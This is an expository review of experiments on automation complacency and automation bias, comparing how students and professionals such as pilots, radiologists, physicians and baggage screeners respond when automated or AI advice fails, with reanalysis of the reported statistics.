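*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence that students become complacent. Forty students completed four 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected faults. For some students, the routine corrected a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, the share switched between a high and a low level every ten minutes.

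Students noticed about 33% of the faults that the automated routine missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept switching. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, the students only had to watch the gauges, and they noticed about 97% of the faults whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so the faults were easy to see for anyone who was looking.

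Cockpit equipment is much more like the routine that never changed, since an autopilot that worked yesterday nearly always works today. If the result carries over to pilots, they spend their careers under the condition where the students did worst. But all the students in the main experiment had some form of automation, so the difference between 33% and 82% doesn't show how many faults they would have caught while steering and watching the gauges themselves.

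### Students with and without an aid

Skitka made that comparison in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

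The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them their other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student didn't respond at all, so pressing the wrong button didn't count as a miss. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

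The students missed failures even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Operators who expect an aid to fail fairly often can evidently still miss its failures, so scepticism about automation may not be enough to protect professionals either.

Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They made about 83 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, compared with about 72 for students without it, but about six fewer on the 12 planned failures. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the missed events are, and missing an engine fire is far more serious than reporting a position late.

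### Pilots on the students' task

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and colleagues (1998) in which non-pilots and pilots with an average of about 440 flight hours did the same task. Both groups became complacent, but the pilots detected more of the automation's failures.

These pilots were well beyond the beginner stage but not very experienced by airline standards. US rules generally require 1,500 flight hours before a pilot can fly for an airline. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about captains with decades of service.

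The pilots' advantage is also hard to interpret, because they may be better at this sort of task with or without automation. Suppose that pilots detect 60% of the faults that the automation misses, and non-pilots detect 40%. If the pilots would have caught 90% by hand and the non-pilots 70%, automation lowers both groups' detection rates by 30 percentage points, and flying experience has done nothing to reduce complacency. But if both groups would have caught 70% by hand, automation lowers the pilots' rate by only 10 points and the non-pilots' by 30. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth just from knowing that pilots detect more failures.

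The simplified task might also make pilots look more complacent than they are at work, since it gives them little chance to use what they know about real engines.

### Realistic equipment

Galster and Parasuraman (2001) partly answered this objection in a paper on remedies for complacency. They tested general aviation pilots qualified to fly by instruments alone. General aviation covers most civil flying outside the airlines. The pilots flew a simulator with an engine alerting system like those in real cockpits. The system monitored the engines and displayed a message when something was wrong. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than when they monitored the engines themselves.

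The same kind of pilot did the same job with and without the alerting system, and missed more engine malfunctions with it. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain this, because the pilots could read the engine instruments themselves.

Air traffic controllers have a different job. They look for two aircraft whose paths will bring them too close together, and these may be among many aircraft that are safe. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of a proposed system that would let pilots choose more of their own routes, which makes traffic less predictable. An automated aid warned of conflicts several minutes in advance.

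When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid failed to predict one conflict. The controllers were better at detecting that conflict without the aid, and their eye movements suggest that they looked at the radar less when they had the aid.

A single failure is more realistic than a dozen in an hour, which could make participants more alert than they would be at work. But with a single failure, each controller provides only one yes-or-no result. If 10 out of 20 controllers noticed a conflict, for example, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. An experiment like this can detect a large effect of automation but can't measure its size precisely.

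The controllers also had a great deal of expertise in their job but very little experience with the aid, like any controller in the first weeks after a new tool arrives. Metzger and Parasuraman's result shows that knowing the job isn't enough to protect controllers from missing automation failures, but it doesn't show what effect long use of the aid would have.

### Airline pilots and false warnings

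The airline pilots tested in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) had both kinds of experience. All 25 flew modern airliners, in which computers manage much of the flight and screens have replaced most of the dials. In a simulator, the automation failed several times without alerting the pilots, for example by not making a change it should have made. On average, the pilots missed a little over half of these failures.

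The pilots also received a false message that an engine was on fire. The other signs of a fire were absent, but those who got the message shut the engine down. Afterwards, many of them remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

These false memories suggest that the error was not due to ignorance. The pilots "remembered" the signs that a real fire would have produced, so they evidently knew what to look for. But this knowledge seems to have filled in their memory of the event instead of prompting them to check for those signs.

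The pilots' response may, however, be partly a reasonable judgment about which mistake to risk. An engine fire is an emergency, fire warnings are usually genuine, and a modern airliner can fly on one engine. Shutting down a healthy engine is an error, but ignoring a real fire could be much worse. This reasoning doesn't excuse the failures that the pilots missed, because they gained nothing by not noticing them.

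Skitka's students also faced a different situation from the pilots. They knew that their gauges were right and that the aid might be wrong, and a wrong button press had no serious consequences even within the simulation. They therefore had less reason than the pilots to obey the aid, but they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

Skitka gives two possible reasons for such errors. People may follow the aid's instruction without looking at anything else, or they may look at the other evidence and give it too little weight. Domain expertise should help more in the second case, because people can't apply their expertise to evidence they never look at. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), which reports a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission errors to a mixture of the two, in which people failed to take information into account and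 also believed that the aid's judgment was better than their own.

### Remedies for students and for pilots

That experiment mainly tested whether people make fewer errors when they are held accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer automation-related errors. Mosier and colleagues had tried something similar with the airline pilots in 1998, but it made no significant difference.

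One explanation is that the pilots already felt accountable. Airline pilots are responsible for the aircraft every working day, so a researcher's instructions may add little to that feeling. The pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But they weren't randomly assigned to feel this way. More careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, so we can't conclude that making pilots feel more responsible would make them check more.

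Another possible remedy is a second person. Airliners have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes, and an experiment on a student working alone lacks this safeguard. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues therefore tested students in crews of two as well as alone (*Automation Bias and Errors*, 2000). Some students received training about automation bias, and some saw prompts to verify what the aid told them. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid didn't announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

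Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) then ran a similar experiment with professional airline crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. A second pilot again did not remove the bias, and crews also had false memories of the engine fire. But this time neither the training nor the prompts had a detectable effect.

So the students' results were a good guide to whether pilots would have the same problem and whether a crewmate would solve it, but a worse guide to what else might help. Accountability and training both reduced errors among students, while similar measures didn't noticeably help pilots.

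This finding is tentative because professional crews are hard to recruit, and a modest benefit can easily go undetected in a small sample. The pilots also flew a realistic simulator, while the students had a much simpler task, so the difference may be due to the task as much as to the people. Still, it makes sense that an instruction to check the instruments would help students more, since pilots already learned to do this in flight school.

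### Choosing between a human and an AI

A French experiment shows that comparing students in one study with professionals in another can mislead. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, began with two earlier studies in which people chose between a human adviser and an automated one. In the first, 40 people from an air base, with an average age of 36, chose the automated adviser more often as the risk increased. In the second, 126 students with an average age of 19 showed no significant preference. Based on these results and other work on age, Marchand and colleagues expected older and more experienced aircrew to favour AI advice.

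They then tested 37 student military pilots and 37 pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons on the same task. The students were aged 20 to 28 and knew about air missions mainly in theory. The squadron members were aged 29 to 46 and had flown real missions in support of troops on the ground. All 74 were men.

The participants had to identify an enemy target close to friendly forces. On each trial they saw two satellite images of different places, both matching the target's description. One came from a military controller on the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave each adviser's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants had five seconds to choose an image, and they made 64 choices, four for each combination of labels. The table shows how often they chose the human controller's image.

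| Adviser with the higher stated reliability | Student pilots | Experienced aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Human controller | 76% | 89% |
| Neither (equal reliability) | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 37% | 28% |

When the human and AI advisers were equally reliable, the experienced aircrew chose the human 71% of the time, clearly more than half. The students chose the human 60% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from an even split. Marchand and colleagues conclude that the preference for the human is stronger among experts. Their data point that way but don't establish it, because the difference between the groups wasn't significant either. A gap this large would arise about 8% of the time by chance if the groups were really alike.

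There is better evidence that the experienced aircrew paid more attention to the reliability labels. On average, they chose the more reliable adviser about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for the students, a significant difference. The difference was clearest when the human was more reliable. When the AI was more reliable, the aircrew chose it somewhat more often than the students did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

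The experts are hard to describe as simply for or against automation, because they were more willing than the students to follow the human when the human was better, and at least as willing to follow the AI when the AI was better. Marchand and colleagues suggest that squadron training and real missions may make aircrew respond more uniformly. But the two groups also differed by 14 years in average age, and the experienced aircrew had worked with human controllers before. They therefore knew what a human controller could do, whereas the AI drone was hypothetical for everyone.

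Marchand and colleagues also conclude that automation bias was absent from their experiment. That is true if the term means preferring a machine's advice to a person's. But the experiment couldn't show whether participants would neglect other evidence. The two images were equally plausible by design and there was no raw data to check, so the labels were the only sensible basis for a choice. A pilot who prefers a human controller to a drone on this task could still miss a failed fuel display, because in that case no person is giving her competing advice.

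### Whether professionals are equally affected

Experiments show that pilots and controllers also miss automation failures. On tasks close to their own work, Galster and Parasuraman's pilots and Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did worse with an aid that failed than without it. Complacency is therefore probably not limited to undergraduates who are bored or don't know what they are looking at. The results also fit the explanation based on limited attention.

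These experiments mostly weren't designed to test whether professionals are affected as much as students. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their aid didn't announce, and the airline pilots missed a little over half, but the tasks were too different for this to show that pilots are worse. The students were looking for a gauge in a red zone, while the pilots had to notice that a complex system had quietly failed to do something. Mosier and colleagues also had no group of pilots flying the same situations without automation, so we don't know how many of the failures the pilots would have missed anyway.

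A proper answer requires comparing students and professionals on the same task, each with and without the aid, to see whether the aid's failures harm one group's performance more than the other's. Of the experiments above, the one by Singh and colleagues comes closest, because pilots and non-pilots did the same task. A newer experiment, *The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026), also gave flight experts and novices the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. It varied the reliability of the automated gauge monitoring and measured mental workload and performance on both the manual and automated tasks. The workload and manual-task results could help show whether any advantage the experts have comes from having attention to spare.

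Even this design would mainly show whether flying experience matters on simple gauges. But students would be hard to include in an experiment with a realistic engine display, because they would miss many of the faults with or without automation. If they caught only 10% without it, automation could hardly lower that rate, and they might appear less complacent than the pilots.

The experiments also leave out the decision whether to use automation at all, which pilots often make at work. Students in the classic experiments couldn't switch it off. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, let 17 active-duty military aviators make that decision in a US Army version of the task battery. Automation was available for all four tasks and was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators could turn it on themselves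 or accept a prompt to do so.

They most readily turned on the automation without a prompt for steering and fuel management, which change constantly, and they were more likely to accept a prompt when their mental workload was high. This is sensible, but it means they handed over tasks when they had the least attention to spare for checking them. Using the automation for an additional 10% of the time was associated with a score about one point higher. The automation didn't make the work feel easier for them or for Skitka's students.

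The aviators' stated trust in automation didn't predict how much they used it, although a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest relationship. Ranes and colleagues had no student group, and they measured how much people used the automation, not how many of its failures they missed. But their results suggest that the number of failures a pilot misses in practice depends partly on when she chooses to rely on the automation. If pilots make that choice better than students do, an experiment in which the automation is always on will underestimate the value of their experience. The same experiment will make pilots look safer than they are if they hand over more tasks because automation has rarely failed in their experience.

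## Whether clinical experience protects against wrong advice

Students and airline pilots can rarely do the same realistic task, but a medical student can attempt a diagnosis from the same X-ray as a senior radiologist. Researchers in medicine can therefore give identical cases to people at several levels of experience. If experience protects against wrong advice, each level should be harder to mislead than the one below it.

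### Radiologists at three levels of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists placed each mammogram in a category of BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with the category the AI supposedly recommended. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

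| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who had over 15 years' experience on average, gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said it was surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

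When the advice was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists were only five points more accurate than inexperienced ones, so most of the improvement came among the very experienced. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly the suggestions biased the ratings when the suggested category was too high. Moderate experience also helped on this measure, with average scores of 4.0 for inexperienced, 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

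Five people is a small group, but the difference between very experienced and inexperienced radiologists is probably real. Given how much scores varied within each group, the true average score with wrong advice could plausibly be between 34% and 57% for the very experienced radiologists and between 10% and 29% for the inexperienced ones.

The difference is harder to interpret because the radiologists never read the mammograms without the AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging notes in its report on the study. The drops in the table therefore combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. Part of the experienced radiologists' advantage may just be greater skill at the task, as with the pilots who caught more automation failures than non-pilots did. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, and very experienced ones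 70%, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by about 30 and 25 points respectively, a much smaller difference than the table suggests.

### Medical students and doctors examining eardrums

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish experiment in which medical students and primary care physicians first assessed 21 photographs of eardrums without help. They had 30 seconds per photograph to decide whether the eardrum was normal, was acutely infected, or had fluid behind it without an acute infection. Straight afterwards they saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities for each diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

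The advice raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%. To measure automation bias, Hedman and colleagues looked at the cases in which a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Participants then gave a wrong answer 174 times and kept the right one 148 times. The index is the ratio of these two counts, about 1.2.

A value of 1 means that participants abandoned as many right answers as they kept. If the advice had no effect, the value would be close to 0. The table gives the index for each group and the equivalent percentage of right answers that participants abandoned. The last two rows give accuracy on the three photographs for which the AI was wrong.

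| | Medical students | Doctors, up to 5 years | Doctors, 6–10 years | Doctors, 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Automation bias index | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Right answers abandoned | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Accuracy without the AI | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Accuracy with its wrong advice | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

Wrong suggestions lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs by 20 points, slightly more than the students' 18, so Hedman and colleagues are too generous in concluding that these doctors were not misled. The students lost a larger proportion of their correct answers, about half compared with just over a third, because they started with fewer.

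The steady decline in the index is also less certain than it looks. Hedman and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it, and each participant saw only three photographs with wrong advice, so the 34 most experienced doctors had about 57 right answers in total that they could abandon, and the students had about 77. A rough calculation that treats these decisions as independent gives a plausible range of 0.5 to 1.5 for the doctors' index and 0.9 to 2.3 for the students'. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

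The three photographs were also unusually difficult. Without advice, participants diagnosed 41% of them correctly, compared with 67% of the others. Participants had only three options, so some of their correct answers were presumably guesses, and it is reasonable to give up a guess when an apparently competent adviser disagrees.

The most experienced doctors also made better use of correct advice. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the students. A general distrust of AI would have made them reject good advice as well as bad, so their lower bias index, if real, probably reflects better judgment about individual cases.

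### Skin diseases

A larger experiment seems to show much stronger protection. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, and 320 medical students. Both groups typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, with and without an AI that was right on about 79% of them. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, while the students relied on it more. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the study, that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

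But wrong advice could hardly lower the physicians' accuracy, because their first diagnosis without the AI was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw two or three photographs with wrong advice. If they were as accurate on these as on the others, the whole group would have had only about 44 correct answers that the advice could change, and many physicians would have had none. A physician who was wrong both before and after seeing the advice didn't catch the AI's error, even though her accuracy stayed the same.

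Xu and colleagues also compared the proportions of physicians and students who were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. The proportion was about seven percentage points higher among students after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Participants with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. However, this definition mixes reliance with skill. A student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis and enters a different wrong one counts as deferential, although she didn't defer. Less skilled people will do this more often, however independent they are.

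*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, goes further and says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". A comparison of students with physicians can't establish that, because it doesn't show whether physicians with 20 years' experience are more resilient than those with two.

Physicians may also need to form their own opinion before experience can help them. Among physicians who got a written explanation from a language model, seeing the AI's answer before giving their own raised the proportion who were deferential by 19 percentage points. But Xu and colleagues had divided the physicians among eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to about four people.

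Specialists start with more correct answers, and they abandon some of them after seeing wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 written questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer, with supporting passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook, and could revise their own. The model made the errors itself, which makes this experiment more realistic than those with invented advice.

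The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician switched to a wrong answer. Whether they switched seems to have depended on the cited passages. Physicians abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when they thought at least one passage supported the model, but only two of 25 when they thought none did.

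Specialist knowledge evidently didn't stop physicians from accepting a wrong answer that seemed well supported. But they judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already inclined to agree with it may have been quicker to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the passages and had only 48 cases, so it's unclear how much the citations changed physicians' minds.

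### Whether physicians notice that an AI is unreliable

Wrong advice would do less harm if doctors learned from their patients' outcomes which advice to ignore. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians continued to act on an AI's false classification of patients even though they saw whether each patient recovered. The invented drug in that experiment worked. A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that had no effect, so 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it.

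The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive to it and to 37% of those it had labeled less sensitive. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 out of 100 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 0.

Part of the explanation may be that the AI's labels influenced which outcomes the physicians saw. On average, physicians treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those recovered. They left only six or seven untreated, so they had little chance to discover that patients in this group recovered just as often without the drug. This can't be the whole explanation, because physicians left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them a reasonable comparison, and they still thought the drug worked moderately well for that group.

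Neither experiment included non-physicians. The internet users in the earlier study also made both mistakes, but the studies aren't closely comparable, because only the physicians' instructions explicitly attributed the classification to an AI. The comparison suggests that physicians are prone to the same mistakes, but it can't show whether they are less prone to them. The physicians had worked for an average of 13 years in the first experiment and 11 in the second, but the researchers didn't analyse whether the more experienced ones learned more from the outcomes.

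On a charitable interpretation, the physicians were sensible to trust the AI at first. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody could have prior knowledge of an invented disease. The physicians' final ratings are harder to defend, because by then they had seen the outcomes of 60 patients.

### Faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors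 in three of the six cases.

The physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

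No group worked without ChatGPT, so some of that loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore can't show how untrained physicians would have done, and the course may still have helped. The trial also didn't compare junior and senior physicians.

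Physicians can also err by making too little use of good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, some fully qualified and some still in specialist training, worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who make so little use of good advice might do very well in an experiment that gave them only bad advice, so resisting wrong advice isn't enough to show good judgment.

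### Real aids and rare errors

Several of these experiments used invented advice, and in some of them it was wrong far more often than a usable product's advice would be. Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 mammograms is well above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients.

How much experience improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were correct on about 71% of the 40 mammograms, and the inexperienced ones on about 62%. If the AI had been wrong only 2% of the time and the radiologists had responded in the same way, the figures would have been about 82% and 78%. But people tend to check a highly reliable aid less, so radiologists of every level might catch a smaller share of its errors. Experiments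 with frequent errors can therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice while understating the chance that each error misleads someone.

Skilled readers can also do worse with an aid than without one. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI. Where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked at these cases less. Unlike the experiment with BI-RADS categories, this study had the same readers examine the same cases both ways, so case difficulty can't explain the drop. But the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

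An AI aid that makes mammogram readers more likely to overlook the cancers it misses can still help them find more cancers in total. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening.

### Years of experience and skill

Most comparisons of junior and senior doctors use years of work as a measure of skill, which can be unreliable. Hedman and colleagues tested doctors in general practice and students who had completed a course on the ear, nose and throat. Without advice, the students were right 64% of the time across all 21 eardrum photographs. Doctors with up to five years' experience were right 61% of the time, those with six to ten years 64%, and those with 11 or more 69%. Doctors with up to ten years' experience therefore did no better than the students. Hedman and colleagues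 acknowledge that years of clinical work don't necessarily correspond to experience with ear infections.

Specialty may matter as much as seniority. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. A senior physician working outside her specialty could therefore be easier to mislead than a younger specialist, and a study that groups doctors only by years of experience would miss this.

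Other results suggest that specialists' experience makes little difference to some kinds of reliance. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that experience was related to whether dermatologists used advice at all, but not to how far they moved towards it once they did. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 61 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and then with explanations as well. The explanations improved their accuracy, but the improvement was unrelated to their experience (a correlation of −0.08, where 0 means no relationship). That study measured the benefit of explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about resistance to wrong advice.

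Routine use of AI may also change what years of experience indicate about a doctor's skill. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they still performed without AI. The researchers had no comparison group, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the decline. But if regular use of AI does weaken unaided skill, a doctor who has worked with it for 15 years may be less able to recognize its errors than one who has worked without it for as long.

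## Whether experts trust and follow automated advice less

Very experienced doctors seem somewhat harder to mislead than beginners, which fits a broader claim that novices rely too much on automated advice and experts too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* attributes this pattern mainly to confidence, because people who feel capable are less willing to defer to others.

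A designer who tests an aid on students and sees them accept wrong advice may add warnings to make users more sceptical. If experts trust and follow automated advice less than students do, the professionals who will use the aid already reject too much of its good advice, and the warnings will make them reject more of it.

Experts could trust or follow an aid less in several ways, which makes the claim harder to test. They might say they trust it less, agree with it less often, or change their minds less when it disagrees with them.

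### Baggage screeners and students

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students the same task. Participants looked at 265 X-ray images of cabin bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. They clicked "OK" if they saw no weapon, and otherwise marked the weapon and clicked "Not OK". The researchers excluded one student for very poor performance, which left 15 screeners and 15 students with an automated aid, and the same numbers without one.

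When the aid detected something, it drew a red frame around either the whole bag or the suspicious item, depending on a setting that participants could change at any time. Otherwise it displayed "No target". Participants could also turn the aid off. The aid was 75% reliable and never displayed "No target" for a bag that contained a weapon. Its errors were split evenly between false alarms on harmless bags and miscues, in which the bag contained a weapon but the aid pointed to something else. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

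The screeners did much better than the students in a pre-test without the aid, so their expertise applied to this task. It might have helped them even more at an airport. The researchers removed colour from the images because students don't know what the colours mean, and they left out explosives, which are harder to recognize. The screeners were also fairly new to the job, with less than a year and a half of experience on average.

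The researchers measured performance with *d′* ("d prime"), which expresses how well someone distinguishes bags with weapons from bags without. Counting the weapons a person finds isn't enough, because someone who rejects every bag will find them all. The formula therefore combines two rates. The hit rate is the share of bags with weapons that a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that she rejects:

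*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who rejects 84% of the bags with weapons and 16% of the harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2, while someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0.

The researchers also calculated *c*, which measures how reluctant a person is to report a weapon. It is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. If *c* is positive, the person misses weapons more often than she raises false alarms.

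| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d′* | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| *c* | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Weapons correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Estimated hit rate | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The last two rows are estimates from the average *d′* and *c*, not figures that Chavaillaz and colleagues report.

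The aid clearly improved the students' *d′* and barely changed the screeners'. The difference between the two gains narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but students did gain significantly more than screeners in locating weapons. The researchers had also expected students to follow the aid more, but screeners did. When the aid reported a weapon, screeners rejected the bag 76% of the time and students 58%, so screeners showed more compliance. When it reported no weapon, screeners passed the bag 96% of the time and students 88%, so screeners also showed more reliance in the narrow sense.

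Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners were better at judging how reliable the aid was. As evidence, they note that screeners agreed with 76% of its alarms, close to its 75% reliability, and with 96% of its "No target" messages, which were 100% accurate. They also suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions, while students used it as a guide.

### How often they would have agreed anyway

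Even if baggage screeners couldn't see the aid's messages, they would agree with it about most bags, because both would usually be right. Students would agree with it less often under the same conditions because they make more mistakes. Before concluding that screeners follow the aid more, we need to know how often each group would agree with it without seeing its messages.

Chavaillaz and colleagues don't calculate this, but it can be estimated roughly from the groups without the aid. Rearranging the definitions of *d′* and *c* gives *z*(hit rate) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(false-alarm rate) = −*d′*/2 − *c*. For screeners without the aid, *z*(hit rate) is 1.145 − 0.43 = 0.715, which is a hit rate of 76%, and *z*(false-alarm rate) is −1.145 − 0.43 = −1.575, which is a false-alarm rate of 6%. The same calculation gives students a hit rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 11%.

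The "no target" message is simpler to analyze. The aid never missed a weapon, so this message was always right. A person who ignored it would still agree with it whenever she avoided a false alarm, which would be 94% of the time for screeners and 89% for students.

For alarms, we also need to know how many of the flagged bags contained a weapon, and the description of the aid can be read in two ways. If the aid failed on 25% of all images, then in every 100 images it flagged all 50 bags with weapons and 12.5 harmless ones, so 80% of its alarms were for bags with weapons. A screener who ignored the aid would reject 76% of the bags with weapons and 6% of the harmless ones, and would therefore agree with 62% of the alarms. If the aid instead failed on 25% of its alarms, half of those failures were miscues on bags that did contain weapons, so 87.5% of its alarms were for bags with weapons. The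 screener would then agree with 67% of the alarms. Students who ignored the aid would agree with 41% under the first reading and 43% under the second.

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with alarms, measured | 76% | 58% |
| Agreement with alarms if they ignored the aid, estimated | 62–67% | 41–43% |
| Difference | 9–14 points | 15–17 points |
| Agreement with "No target", measured | 96% | 88% |
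| Agreement with "No target" if they ignored the aid, estimated | 94% | 89% |

The screeners' greater accuracy alone would make them agree with alarms about 22 to 24 percentage points more often than students, but the measured gap was only 18 points. Most or all of that gap probably reflects the screeners' skill at finding weapons, so it is weak evidence that they were more willing to follow the aid.

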